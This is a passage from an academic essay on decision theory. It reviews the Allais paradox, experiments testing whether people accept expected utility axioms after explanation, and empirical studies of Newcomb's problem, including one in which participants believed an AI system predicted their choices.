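DiGiovanni objects that this shows only that her preferences lead to a bad pattern if she acts on all of them in turn. It does not identify anything wrong with preferring the clock to the mug. She could prevent the pattern by committing in advance to stop trading, which he thinks would be sensible because her existing beliefs and values recommend it. He makes the same objection to a recent argument by Tarsney and colleagues against incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Their argument relies on principles about choices across several situations, and DiGiovanni thinks it doesn't explain what is wrong with the preferences in any single situation.

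This conclusion does not follow from his argument about verdicts, which relied on the fact that verdicts are claims that there are reasons for an act. The principle that preferences should not be circular is not a claim of this kind, and it seems right in itself to many people. To exclude it, DiGiovanni needs the further premise that only an agent's values and beliefs can give her reasons for her preferences. He acknowledges that there is a lot more to say about this.

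The woman also has a reason not to make all three trades, because by her own standards she would certainly have been better off keeping the mug than ending up with the mug and $3 less. That reason counts against the sequence of trades, but it does not show that any of her three preferences is mistaken, let alone which one. To argue from it to transitivity, a defender has to add that rational preferences should be safe to act on every time, without any special commitments.

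Someone who accepts a principle about single choices may find it difficult to reject a similar one about sequences. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing: an agent should not choose an act if she knows that some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. Arif Ahmed argues that whatever makes this principle plausible also supports a matching one for sequences of choices, which CDT appears to violate. A causal decision theorist who wants to keep only the first principle has to explain the difference.

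Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT's behaviour in Death in Damascus could be turned into a money pump, though they do not construct one. They imagine offering the woman a random coin for $1. If she lets the coin decide where she goes, Death cannot predict her and she has a 50% chance of surviving. A follower of CDT refuses the coin because, when she compares her options, she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, and so acts as if she already had at least a 50% chance. If DiGiovanni is right, turning this into a money pump would add little. But the objection to refusing the coin does not need a sequence of choices, because she knows she is certain to die without it.

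## Experiments on whether people accept the axioms of rational choice

A principle of expected utility theory also conflicts with people's verdicts in a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. The problem involves only lottery tickets and no predictor, so researchers can offer people similar choices for real money, explain the principle to those who break it, and see whether they change their minds.

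### The Allais problem

A woman faces two separate choices. In the first, she can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, she can have either an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise she gets nothing.

Many people take the certain $1 million in choice one and the chance of $5 million in choice two. Each answer seems sensible. In choice one, it looks reckless to risk a guaranteed fortune. In choice two, they will probably get nothing either way, so accepting a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower looks like a good deal for a prize five times as large.

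But nobody who maximises expected utility can give both answers. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who prefers the certain million in choice one must have

u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1) + 0.01 × u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

Someone who prefers the chance of $5 million in choice two must have

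0.10 × u(5) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1)

This is the reverse of the earlier result, so no utilities can satisfy both. For example, if winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $1 million has a utility of 10, the first preference requires the utility of $5 million to be less than 11, and the second requires it to be more than 11. The theory allows people to take the safer option both times or gamble both times, depending on their attitude to risk, but it rules out the popular combination.

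The cause of the contradiction is easier to see if someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets to determine the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice one, certain million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Choice one, gamble | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Choice two, 11% chance | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Choice two, 10% chance | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

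In both choices, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option she takes. The American statistician Leonard Savage made the sure-thing principle one of his axioms for expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* explains that, under this principle, an agent comparing two acts ignores the states in which they have identical consequences. If she ignores the last column, the two choices are the same, so she should answer them the same way.

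Allais thought it was reasonable to answer the two choices differently. A defender of his view can say that certainty is valuable in itself, or that a woman who gambles in choice one and gets nothing will bitterly regret turning down a million. The table makes the appeal to regret less convincing, because if ticket 1 comes up after she gambles in choice two, she can see that the other option would also have paid a million.

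A theorist who wants to keep expected utility can treat "nothing, after refusing a guaranteed million" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". The two inequalities then no longer conflict, because u(0) refers to a different outcome in each. But if theorists can redescribe outcomes whenever they like, they can make any set of choices fit the theory, and no choices would count as irrational.

Other theorists change the formula instead. Suppose an agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Let $0 be worth 0 to her, $1 million 1 and $5 million 2. In choice one, the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. In choice two, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.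 This agent gives the popular answers by following a definite rule. Whether the rule is a good one depends partly on whether rationality requires the sure-thing principle.

### Savage's revision

Allais put the problem to Savage at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden report in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage violated his own theory and then convinced himself that he had made an error.

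He did this by noticing that his choice makes no difference if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up. Both choices therefore depend on whether, if one of the first eleven tickets comes up, he would rather have $1 million for certain or a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. He preferred the certain prize and saw that this preference should decide both choices, so he kept his answer to choice one and changed his answer to choice two. In 1954 he wrote that by reversing his preference he had "corrected an error", which Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) quote at the start of *When Choices Are Mistakes*.

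Savage let an intuition about a principle overrule a verdict about a case, whereas a one-boxer who rejects causal decision theory because of Newcomb's problem does the opposite. But Savage could learn from the principle only that his two answers were inconsistent. He decided which one to change by relying on another verdict, his preference for the certain million over the ten-in-eleven chance. Someone with the opposite preference could accept the same principle and switch to the gamble in choice one instead.

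Savage's change of mind did not end the dispute. *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014) argues that the two sides had irreconcilable views about knowledge. Allais treated every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute directly, while Savage saw axioms as more general characterisations. Allais also proposed that researchers could learn what is rational partly by observing people whom everyone regards as rational. Savage would have been a good subject for such a study, but he first broke the axiom and then decided to obey it. Researchers would have to decide which response was rational before they could use him as evidence for either side.

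### Explaining the axiom to people who break it

Frequent violations of an axiom are not enough to show that people reject it. *Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (2025) reports that both humans and monkeys violate independence, an axiom closely related to the sure-thing principle, across a wide range of probabilities. Some of the human participants' violations correlated with the monkeys', which suggests a shared way of making decisions. But monkeys can't consider whether they endorse the axiom. To find out whether people endorse it, researchers have to explain it to them and let them reconsider.

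In the 1960s, defenders of the axioms commonly held that reasonable people would want to follow them once they understood them. Kenneth MacCrimmon tested this in 1968 with business executives. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes his method as free-form discussion of several principles of decision theory. Such discussions can bring out a person's reasons, but it is hard to tell how much the interviewer influenced any agreement. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) criticises the early experiments for their small samples, weak or missing incentives, and discussions that were unstructured or guided by the experimenter.

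The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead. In 1974 they gave 29 people a version of the Allais problem with imaginary prizes. Each person then read an argument for answering differently and chose again. The most common response still violated Savage's axiom. This shows that a short explanation is not enough to make most people follow the axiom. But the study had only 29 participants and no money at stake, so it is weak evidence of how common such resistance is. People may also resist an argument even when it is good.

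In a study published in 2024, the economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment with 147 volunteers at the University of Osnabrück. Each volunteer made 30 choices between lotteries, including a pair with the structure of the Allais problem, and then repeated that pair after reading an argument. Those who had obeyed the sure-thing principle read Allais's case for breaking it, and those who had broken it read Savage's case for obeying it. One of the choices determined each volunteer's payment, which averaged €13.05.

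Before reading the arguments, 87 people obeyed the principle and 60 broke it. Afterwards, 86 obeyed it and 61 broke it. The totals barely changed even though 65 people changed sides. Savage's argument persuaded 32 people to start obeying the principle, and 33 stopped obeying it after reading Allais's.

The mix of violations also changed. A person can break the principle in Allais's way, by playing safe in the first choice and gambling in the second, or in the reverse way, which nobody seems to have an argument for. The two kinds were about equally common at first, but after the arguments, 50 of the 61 violations were of Allais's kind. Sixteen people gave up Allais's pattern and began to obey the principle, while 31 who had obeyed it switched to Allais's pattern.

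Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais was right and that it can be reasonable to break the axiom. Their results count against the idea that everyone accepts the axiom once somebody explains it. But 44% of the participants changed their answers after reading one argument, so many of the original answers were not settled convictions. Each person also read only the argument against her own answer. If the people who switched to Allais's pattern had then read Savage's reply, some of them might have switched back.

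### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people about general rules before showing them the lotteries. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and covered six axioms. Three are fairly simple: transitivity; the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that if a person chooses A from A, B and C, she also chooses A when only A and B are available; and consistency, which says that if she chooses A over B once, she always does.

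The other three involve probabilities. First-order stochastic dominance requires a person to choose an option if, for every sum of money, it gives her at least as good a chance of winning more than that sum as the other option does. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefer a lottery between A and some third prize to a lottery between B and that same prize, with the same probabilities. Branch independence requires that if two lotteries share an outcome, replacing it in both with another outcome not change which one she prefers. The Allais problem tests branch independence, because its two choices differ only in the prize that tickets 12 to 100 pay.

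Participants saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles, which stood for lotteries they knew little about. They could let the rule choose for them or choose for themselves, and either decision could affect how much money they got. They also saw a reversed version of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. People who agreed to any rule they were shown would have accepted the reversed rules too. Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed rules about 10% of the time.

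Participants then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to tempt them into violating the axioms. People who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not. The difference is not significant, so accepting an axiom evidently did not help people follow it.

Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. In 468 conflicts with the axioms, they changed their choices to fit the axiom 47% of the time, gave up the axiom 13% of the time and left the conflict in place 37% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as cases in which people saw their original choices as mistakes, much as Savage saw his.

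They do not claim that violations are mistakes in general. People changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but in only 34% of conflicts with independence, and they left almost half of the independence conflicts unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of the unresolved conflicts, since people left 31% in place at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, although that difference could be due to chance. Someone who leaves a conflict in place may also think that the rule is right in most cases but wrong in this one, which the experiment gave participants no way to say.

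### A reanalysis and a different design

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data. The original analysis treated several decisions by one person as if they came from different people. It also gave some axioms more weight than others because, for example, there were four questions about stochastic dominance but only one about branch independence. Bayle and colleagues corrected for the repeated decisions and tested each axiom separately. They found only two axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, for which people were significantly more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its reversed version.

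For some of the other axioms, this is weak evidence that there is no difference, because few people accepted the reversed rules. As a result, the comparison for consistency depends on only 7 conflicts with the reversed version, and the comparison for branch independence depends on only 8. Under Nielsen and Rehbeck's own method, branch independence also passes the test.

There is much more evidence about independence, because Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a second experiment on it with 500 people online. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its reversed version at the same rate. We therefore can't take these corrections as a sign that they understood why the axiom was right. They may still have seen something right in it, since 75% of them had accepted it at the start, compared with 25% for the reversed version.

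Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on the independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 people, which confirmed the original findings but with smaller effects. They suggest that people have trouble recognising violations of the more complicated axioms even when somebody points them out. Another explanation is that people recognise those violations and do not mind them. In either case, people would leave many conflicts uncorrected.

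Critics had said that the design favoured the axioms, because placing them among nonsensical rules made them look better and coloured circles hid the reasons someone might have for breaking them. People who rejected an axiom at the start also never got a chance to revise their choices about it. Herweg and colleagues therefore dropped the reversed rules, called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules, showed what both options would pay in each event, and let everyone revise all their decisions about an axiom together. Their main analysis covers 237 people, mostly undergraduates, tested in Bonn in 2022.

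Fewer people accepted the axioms this time, with 83% accepting stochastic dominance, 68% transitivity, 54% consistency and 40% branch independence. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person changed her choices to fit the axiom and accepted it at the end. They called it intentional if she kept breaking the axiom and rejected it at the end. About 70% of the violations that met either definition were intentional.

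Three axioms appear in both experiments with essentially the same meaning:

| Axiom | Conflicts in which people changed their choices to fit it (Nielsen and Rehbeck) | Clear violations that were intentional (Herweg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 29% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 73% |
| Branch independence | 55% | 91% |

The percentages measure different things, because Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only conflicts involving people who had already accepted the axiom. When Herweg and colleagues also left out everyone who had rejected the axiom at the start, the intentional share fell to 13% for stochastic dominance, 43% for transitivity and 63% for branch independence. So much of the disagreement depends on whether to count these people. Including them seems right if the question is how many people accept the axiom, but it is harder to say how many of them rejected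 it on principle, because some may agree with an axiom and still prefer to make their own choices.

The definitions also affect the result. Someone who broke an axiom she had not accepted at the start could count as an intentional violator without changing anything in the last stage, but to count as having made a mistake, she had to change at least one choice. Tired or inattentive people would therefore tend to end up in the intentional group. Inattention can't explain all the intentional violations, because in about 29% of them the person changed her mind about the axiom, but in the other 71% she could have left every answer as it was.

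One of the questions about stochastic dominance shows how a person might break even a very plausible axiom for a reason:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Option B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options give a 20% chance of €30, but option A gives a 42% chance of €9 and option B a 38% chance, so option A is better according to the axiom. But someone who looks at the last column may dread getting nothing when option B would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with the same probabilities and smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose option B.

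Herweg and colleagues then showed 112 other people the same lotteries but listed only the prizes and their total probabilities, so they could not see which prizes went together. None violated stochastic dominance. This could be because they found it easier to see that option A was better, or because they had nothing to regret. Either way, whether people obey stochastic dominance depends heavily on how the options are presented. By contrast, most clear violations of branch independence were intentional in every format.

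### Insight or deference

People who revise their choices after an explanation may have understood something, or they may be going along with whoever explained it. Humphrey and Kruse told their participants that there were no right answers and that they did not have to do what the economists suggested. They also point out that people who only wanted to please the experimenter should have followed both arguments equally often. But 53% of those who read Savage's argument switched to obeying the principle, while 36% of those who read Allais's switched to his pattern.

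This evidence is weaker than it looks, because different people read the two arguments. Many of those who read Savage's argument had broken the principle in the way nobody defends. They may have done so through carelessness, in which case they would have needed little persuading. Kruse found better evidence in a separate experiment, where people who read one argument were as willing to switch as people who read both. Someone who reads opposing arguments cannot simply obey the experimenter, so this result suggests that obedience was not the main cause of switching.

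If people accept an axiom because they see that it is right, those who understand it best should be the most willing to accept it. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West called this the understanding/acceptance principle and examined it in 1999. Using this principle, researchers could judge an axiom by checking whether acceptance rises with understanding, without first assuming that the axiom is correct.

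In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, participants answered eight questions about how the rules and revisions worked. People with higher scores were more likely to accept the independence axiom and less likely to accept its reversed version. Participants also took a cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers to measure whether people check their first thoughts. Once Nielsen and Rehbeck controlled for understanding, scores on this test did not predict who would accept independence. But people with lower scores were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom, and people who made such revisions tended to make them quickly. If the revisions came from careful reflection, we would expect the opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this analysis only suggestive, and say that a quick revision could also reflect a strong preference.

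Even a strong link between understanding and acceptance would be hard to interpret. People who know more about probability have often taken courses that teach expected utility as the correct theory, so they may accept its axioms partly because their teachers did. To test whether understanding itself leads people to accept the axioms, researchers could take people who have never had such a course and teach them both the axioms and the best objections.

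These experiments also gave people little time to reflect. Humphrey and Kruse's sessions lasted up to 45 minutes, Nielsen and Rehbeck's about an hour, and Herweg and colleagues' about 90 minutes on average. These times included the instructions and dozens of choices about small sums. That is enough time for a person to notice that she has broken a rule, but hardly enough to work out what else would follow from giving it up, as decision theorists have tried to do since 1952.

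### Whether an experiment can falsify a normative theory

The philosopher of economics Francesco Guala has asked whether an experiment can falsify a normative theory. Such a theory predicts only what rational people will choose, so its defender can always say that the people who broke its axioms were not being rational.

A critic who uses these results as an objection also needs a claim about how acceptance is related to rationality. Herweg and colleagues use one from the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who holds that a choice is irrational for a person if she would want to change it after someone explained what was wrong with it, and rational for her if she would keep it. On this definition, an experiment can show directly that breaking an axiom is rational for some people, but not that it is rational for everyone. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, 54 people obeyed the sure-thing principle both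 times and 28 broke it both times, so the principle may be a standard of rationality for the first group but not for the second.

This definition has the same problem as Goodman's account of justification. A gambler who hears why his number is not due and still bets on it would be rational by his own standard. So would someone who kept breaking an axiom because he had misunderstood the explanation. Gilboa could reply that he wants a definition that helps economists give useful advice, and that there is no point in telling people to follow a theory they will keep rejecting. That is a good reason to study acceptance, but it doesn't give someone undecided about the Allais problem a reason to choose one answer over the other.

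The psychologist Jonathan Baron, by contrast, thinks that only philosophical argument should decide the normative theory, because researchers need a fixed standard to identify biases. If they revised the standard to match what people do, they might never find any errors. Cohen's argument that human reasoning must be competent has the same problem. But people who argue about the sure-thing principle usually say at some point that it seems obviously right. If that counts as support for the principle, it should matter whether it also seems right to other people who understand it.

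If considered judgements are prima facie evidence, the experiments support some axioms more than others. People accepted transitivity at high rates in both designs, and in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment they usually corrected their violations of it. The results for the sure-thing principle and branch independence are much more divided, and many people still violate these principles after an explanation. This does not refute the sure-thing principle, because the people who reject it may be wrong, but it counts against the claim that reasonable people will accept the principle once they understand it. Defenders of expected utility have relied on that claim since the 1960s. To show that someone who has followed Savage's reasoning and still prefers Allais's answers is irrational, they need an argument that does not rest only on how obvious the principle seems.

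## Surveys and experiments on Newcomb's problem

When the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first heard of Newcomb's problem, he thought that one should obviously take both boxes and that almost everyone would. If so, a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by always predicting two-boxing. Neal quotes his later admission that he was "factually mistaken" about what people would choose. Decision theorists who call a verdict intuitive usually mean that other people share it, and Stalnaker's mistake is a good reason to check by asking them.

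*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2024) reviews several attempts to measure how people respond to Newcomb's problem and adds two new experiments. It cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, in which about 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and about 40% two-boxing. The rest were unsure, did not know the problem or held some other view. Only about 56% of those who took a side were two-boxers.

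Specialists seem to favour two-boxing more strongly. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, reports that decision theorists with an opinion favour two-boxing by almost three to one. Users of the forum favoured one-boxing by nine to one.

### Early results from people outside philosophy

In 1974, after Martin Gardner had discussed the problem in *Scientific American*, readers sent the magazine their answers. Greene and colleagues counted 652 respondents, 483 of whom (74%) said they would one-box. The article had set out an argument for each choice, so the answers partly reflected which argument readers found more persuasive. People who write to a magazine about a puzzle are also unlikely to be typical of the public.

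Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson ran the first controlled study of Newcomb's problem in 1979. Of their 19 participants, 17 one-boxed. Greene and colleagues suspect that some participants thought their choice could influence the prediction backwards in time.

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to rule out this idea in 1992. In their story, the predictor was a computer program that worked from an existing database. Even so, 26 of their 40 participants (65%) one-boxed. With so few people, the true share could easily be anywhere from 50% to 78%. Shafir and Tversky thought that nobody has grounds to one-box unless the choice can affect the boxes, so they concluded that the one-boxers were engaged in "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if they could change the past without believing that they could.

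That diagnosis assumes that two-boxing is rational. A follower of EDT can one-box without acting as if her choice changed anything. The result can't show that one-boxing is a mistake unless one has already rejected EDT.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Greene and colleagues used a game-show version of Joyce's story about the psychologist and the $1,000 bill. A host offers the participant the $1,000, and she already has $1 million in her bank account if a machine predicted that she would refuse. The machine has made 2 million predictions without a mistake. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing and taking the money to two-boxing. The prizes were imaginary, and participants received $1 or $1.50 for their time.

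The two experiments differed in three ways:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How the machine predicts | Not explained | It uses information collected before the show |
| Comprehension questions about the story | Two, both about cases where the machine is right | Four, including cases where it is wrong |
| Recruitment platform | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| People recruited | 343 | 320 |
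| People kept | 99 | 92 |
| One-boxed | 84 (84.8%) | 31 (33.7%) |

All three features changed at once, so the experiments cannot show which of them reversed the result. Greene and colleagues think the comprehension questions mattered most, since Shafir and Tversky had also explained how the program made its predictions and most people still one-boxed. But that comparison relies on 40 people who took part three decades earlier under different conditions. A better test would vary the three features separately, which takes eight groups. Getting about 90 usable answers per group, at the same exclusion rate, would take about 2,500 recruits.

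The exclusion rate is a problem in itself. Greene and colleagues dropped about 71% of their recruits in each experiment, for failing attention checks, not following instructions or getting a comprehension question wrong. The results therefore describe unusually careful readers. A wrong answer about an unrelated story about a pill was enough to disqualify someone, so the results also leave out some people who may have understood Newcomb's problem perfectly well. The second experiment set a harder test, and its extra questions could have changed people's minds or removed the kind of person who one-boxes.

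### A misunderstanding or an unstable intuition

Greene and colleagues believe that the second experiment removed a misunderstanding. They suspect that people assume, as a rule of thumb, that if two things almost always go together, one causes the other. Someone who applies this rule to a machine with 2 million correct predictions will act as if refusing the $1,000 would bring her the million, even if she would deny believing this. When she has to work out what she would receive if the machine were wrong, she notices that the million is either in her account or not, whatever she does now. On this account, most people reason causally, and the one-boxers in earlier studies had the wrong causal structure in mind.

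Independent work gives this some support. Hagmayer and Sloman report four experiments in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*. They argue that people choose using a causal model of their situation and treat their own choice as an intervention, meaning a change that comes from outside the system, like pushing up the needle of a barometer by hand. The philosopher Dilip Ninan doubts that people's attraction to one-boxing comes from evidential reasoning, because the Smoking Lesion has the same evidential and causal structure as Newcomb's problem, but people do not feel drawn to give up smoking in it.

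Ninan also argues that even a slight suspicion that one's choice affects the prediction can make one-boxing rational by causal standards. Suppose a woman gives probability c to the hypothesis that her choice determines whether the million is there. One-boxing then gains her c × $1,000,000 on average compared with two-boxing, and costs her $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing whenever c is greater than 0.1%. Many people might find it hard to be 99.9% sure that their choice has no influence when the machine has never been wrong in 2 million attempts. If so, their one-boxing is very weak evidence about which theory they would accept.

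The other reading of the experiments is that people have no settled judgement about the problem and respond to whatever they have just been thinking about. The two questions in the first experiment drew attention to the outcomes that make one-boxing attractive, as Greene and colleagues acknowledge. But the additional questions in the second experiment asked people to dwell on mistakes that the machine has never made, which are the outcomes that make two-boxing attractive. If a few questions about payoffs can change the majority from one-boxing to two-boxing, neither majority is strong evidence about rational choice.

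People can also misunderstand the problem in a way that favours two-boxing. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) mentions a suggestion by Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit that intuitions about the case may partly reflect doubt that such a reliable predictor is possible. According to both EDT and CDT, anyone who thinks the machine is just guessing should take the $1,000. Questions about what happens when the machine is wrong could easily encourage this doubt, so the second experiment may have created this misunderstanding while correcting another. The comprehension questions tested whether people knew the payoffs, but not how accurate they thought the machine was or whether they believed their choice could affect the money.

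### Choosing an act and welcoming the news of it

Joyce would take the $1,000. But if he forgot what he had done, he should hope to learn that he had refused it, because he would then almost certainly be a millionaire. He thinks this difference between choosing an act and welcoming the news of it explains why people feel torn about Newcomb's problem. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, thought there was no effective difference between preferring an act and preferring the news of it for someone still deliberating, because "he makes the news".

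Greene and colleagues tested whether ordinary two-boxers draw the distinction. After choosing, participants imagined waking up after a hard night on the town, unable for a moment to remember their decision. They then said what they would prefer to learn they had done:

| | Would prefer to learn they two-boxed | Would prefer to learn they one-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxers, experiment 1 | 9 | 6 |
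| One-boxers, experiment 1 | 8 | 76 |
| Two-boxers, experiment 2 | 56 | 5 |
| One-boxers, experiment 2 | 1 | 30 |

Only 11 of the 191 participants gave the combination of answers that Joyce's account predicts. Greene and colleagues conclude that something else motivates most two-boxers outside philosophy, so causal theorists cannot claim that ordinary two-boxers choose as they do because they grasp this distinction.

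They also suggest that people lack the capacity to draw it, but a single question can't show this. Participants answered the question just after making their choice. Some may have wanted to appear consistent, or may have thought the question was whether they stood by their decision.

Doubt about the machine would also explain the answers. People who think it is guessing expect the same chance of having the million whichever choice they made, so they would be right to prefer learning that they took the $1,000. But if the extra questions in the second experiment taught people only that they could not affect their bank accounts, and left their trust in the machine intact, many of the two-boxers should have hoped to learn that they had refused the $1,000. Only 5 out of 61 did, compared with 6 out of 15 in the first experiment. These numbers are small, and people may have answered this way to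 be consistent, but the results make it harder to say that the second wording revealed people's real causal judgement.

Greene and colleagues also tested whether two-boxing comes from a more general disregard for the past. Many people would rather have a worse pain in the past than a milder one in the future, a preference philosophers call future bias. Greene and colleagues measured it with the story about the pill. In the first experiment, 40% of two-boxers and 36% of one-boxers showed the bias, and in the second, 38% and 42% did. Neither difference is significant. Critics who share Horwich's view that CDT has an arbitrary bias about time therefore can't use these data to explain away two-boxing as a symptom of future bias.

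### Predictions by an AI system, for real money

The largest and most recent set of experiments, in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), consists of four studies with 1,305 people. In the first two, box A held $1 and box B held either $3 or nothing. The instructions said that an AI system had predicted each participant's choice and had put $3 in box B if it expected her to take only that box, and that the contents could no longer change. For a comparison group, a random device determined what was in box B. The AI system did not really predict anything, and in the first study its supposed prediction was the same for everybody.

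In the first study, 41 of 100 people one-boxed when they thought an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 in the random group. In the second study, which had 601 participants, 15.3% one-boxed with the random device and 45.0% with the AI system. Some participants first exchanged messages with a chatbot instructed to make them feel understood and to finish by claiming to know what they would do next. The conversation made no significant difference to the rate of one-boxing, which was 42.0% in this group.

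The random groups are useful because both CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes when a random device fills them. Between 15% and 26% of people left the dollar behind anyway, presumably through confusion or carelessness, which probably also explains some of the one-boxing in the other experiments. But it can't explain why one-boxing was 15 to 30 percentage points more common when people believed that an AI system had predicted their choice.

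Naito and Shirado attribute the increase to evidential reasoning, but their figures do not fit this very well. If the system is right with probability R, EDT values one-boxing at R × $3 and two-boxing at $1 + (1 − R) × $3, so it recommends one-boxing only when R is above 2/3. Participants in the second study estimated on average that the AI system would match their choice about 62% of the time. At that accuracy one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. The one-boxers did not give significantly higher estimates than the two-boxers. If their estimates reflect what they believed, at least some of the one-boxers were not maximising expected value as either EDT or CDT calculates it.

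Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers also tend to act as they expected to, which links their choice to the prediction. They infer this tendency from the pattern of choices and a computational model, because they had no separate measure of it. Participants who liked risk more were more likely to one-box, but beliefs about free will and determinism did not predict who would.

The small prizes make Ninan's explanation less convincing here. One-boxing costs $1 and could gain only $3, so a causal decision theorist would need more than a slight suspicion that her choice determined the contents of box B. She would one-box only if she thought this more than one-third likely.

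A third study used everyday stories with nothing at stake. In one, a phone company has already decided whether to give a customer a cheaper plan, based on a prediction of whether she will use much data. She is then offered 5GB of free data. Declining it is like one-boxing, since it would suggest she is a light user but cannot affect the decision. Across three such stories, 26.7% of answers were equivalent to one-boxing when an AI system had made the prediction, 36.6% when human experts had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction.

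These results partly support Neal's claim that common sense favours two-boxing once the case is realistic, since most people chose the equivalent of two-boxing. But the stories did not specify how accurate the predictor was, so a follower of EDT who thought its accuracy low enough would also accept the free data. A sizeable minority declined the data, which also makes it doubtful that common sense is as clear about such cases as Neal hopes.

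In the fourth study, people played the box game five times and learned the result after each round. When the system always predicted two-boxing, anyone who one-boxed received nothing, and one-boxing fell to 30.6% by the last round. When it always predicted one-boxing, the rate stayed about the same. People can evidently learn from such a game, but here they learned how to play against a fake predictor, whose prediction was the same whatever they chose.

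A real predictor is possible, at least to some extent. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports that researchers could predict 73% of participants' choices in advance from how they moved a computer mouse during the instructions and the decision. With the usual prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing even at much lower accuracy, provided the predictor is about equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal makes equal accuracy a condition of the problem, and Stalnaker's first reaction shows why it matters. In Greene and colleagues' first experiment, a machine that predicted one-boxing for everyone would have been right about 85% of the time, but it would also have put the million in the two-boxers' accounts, so a participant's choice would have been no evidence about the money.

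### Majorities and specialists

Greene and colleagues consider an argument for EDT based on the early polls: most people choose one box, choosing one box reveals an evidential intuition, and a widely shared intuition is a reason to adopt a theory that agrees with it. They reject the first premise because of their second experiment. Naito and Shirado's first two studies also count against it, since a majority two-boxed in every group. The second premise is doubtful too, because a person may one-box out of a vague belief that her choice can influence what is in the boxes, or because she accepts functional decision theory.

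The corresponding argument for CDT is no better. It would have to start from the two-boxing majority in the second experiment, and nearly all of them preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000. They may have been causal reasoners who misread the question about news, or they may not have trusted the machine.

Specialists are much less likely to have misunderstood the problem, and some of them one-box while denying that the choice influences the past. Viger and colleagues compare the choice to the follow-through of a golf swing, which happens after the ball has gone and can't affect its flight. But a golfer who plans to stop as soon as she hits the ball will hit it badly, because the swing is a single movement. In their view, a rational person's choice similarly forms a whole with the states of mind that the predictor examined earlier, so she cannot treat it as separate from the prediction.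 Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a different conclusion. Neither side is thinking magically or has misunderstood the payoffs.

Disagreement among specialists is harder to attribute to confusion than the disagreement found in experiments on the public. If only beginners disagreed, a theorist could hope that a clearer explanation would bring them to agree, as it usually does with the Monty Hall problem. But specialists have already had the explanation and remain divided, so a causal theorist who finds two-boxing obvious and opponents who have the contrary impression cannot dismiss each other's impressions as confusion.

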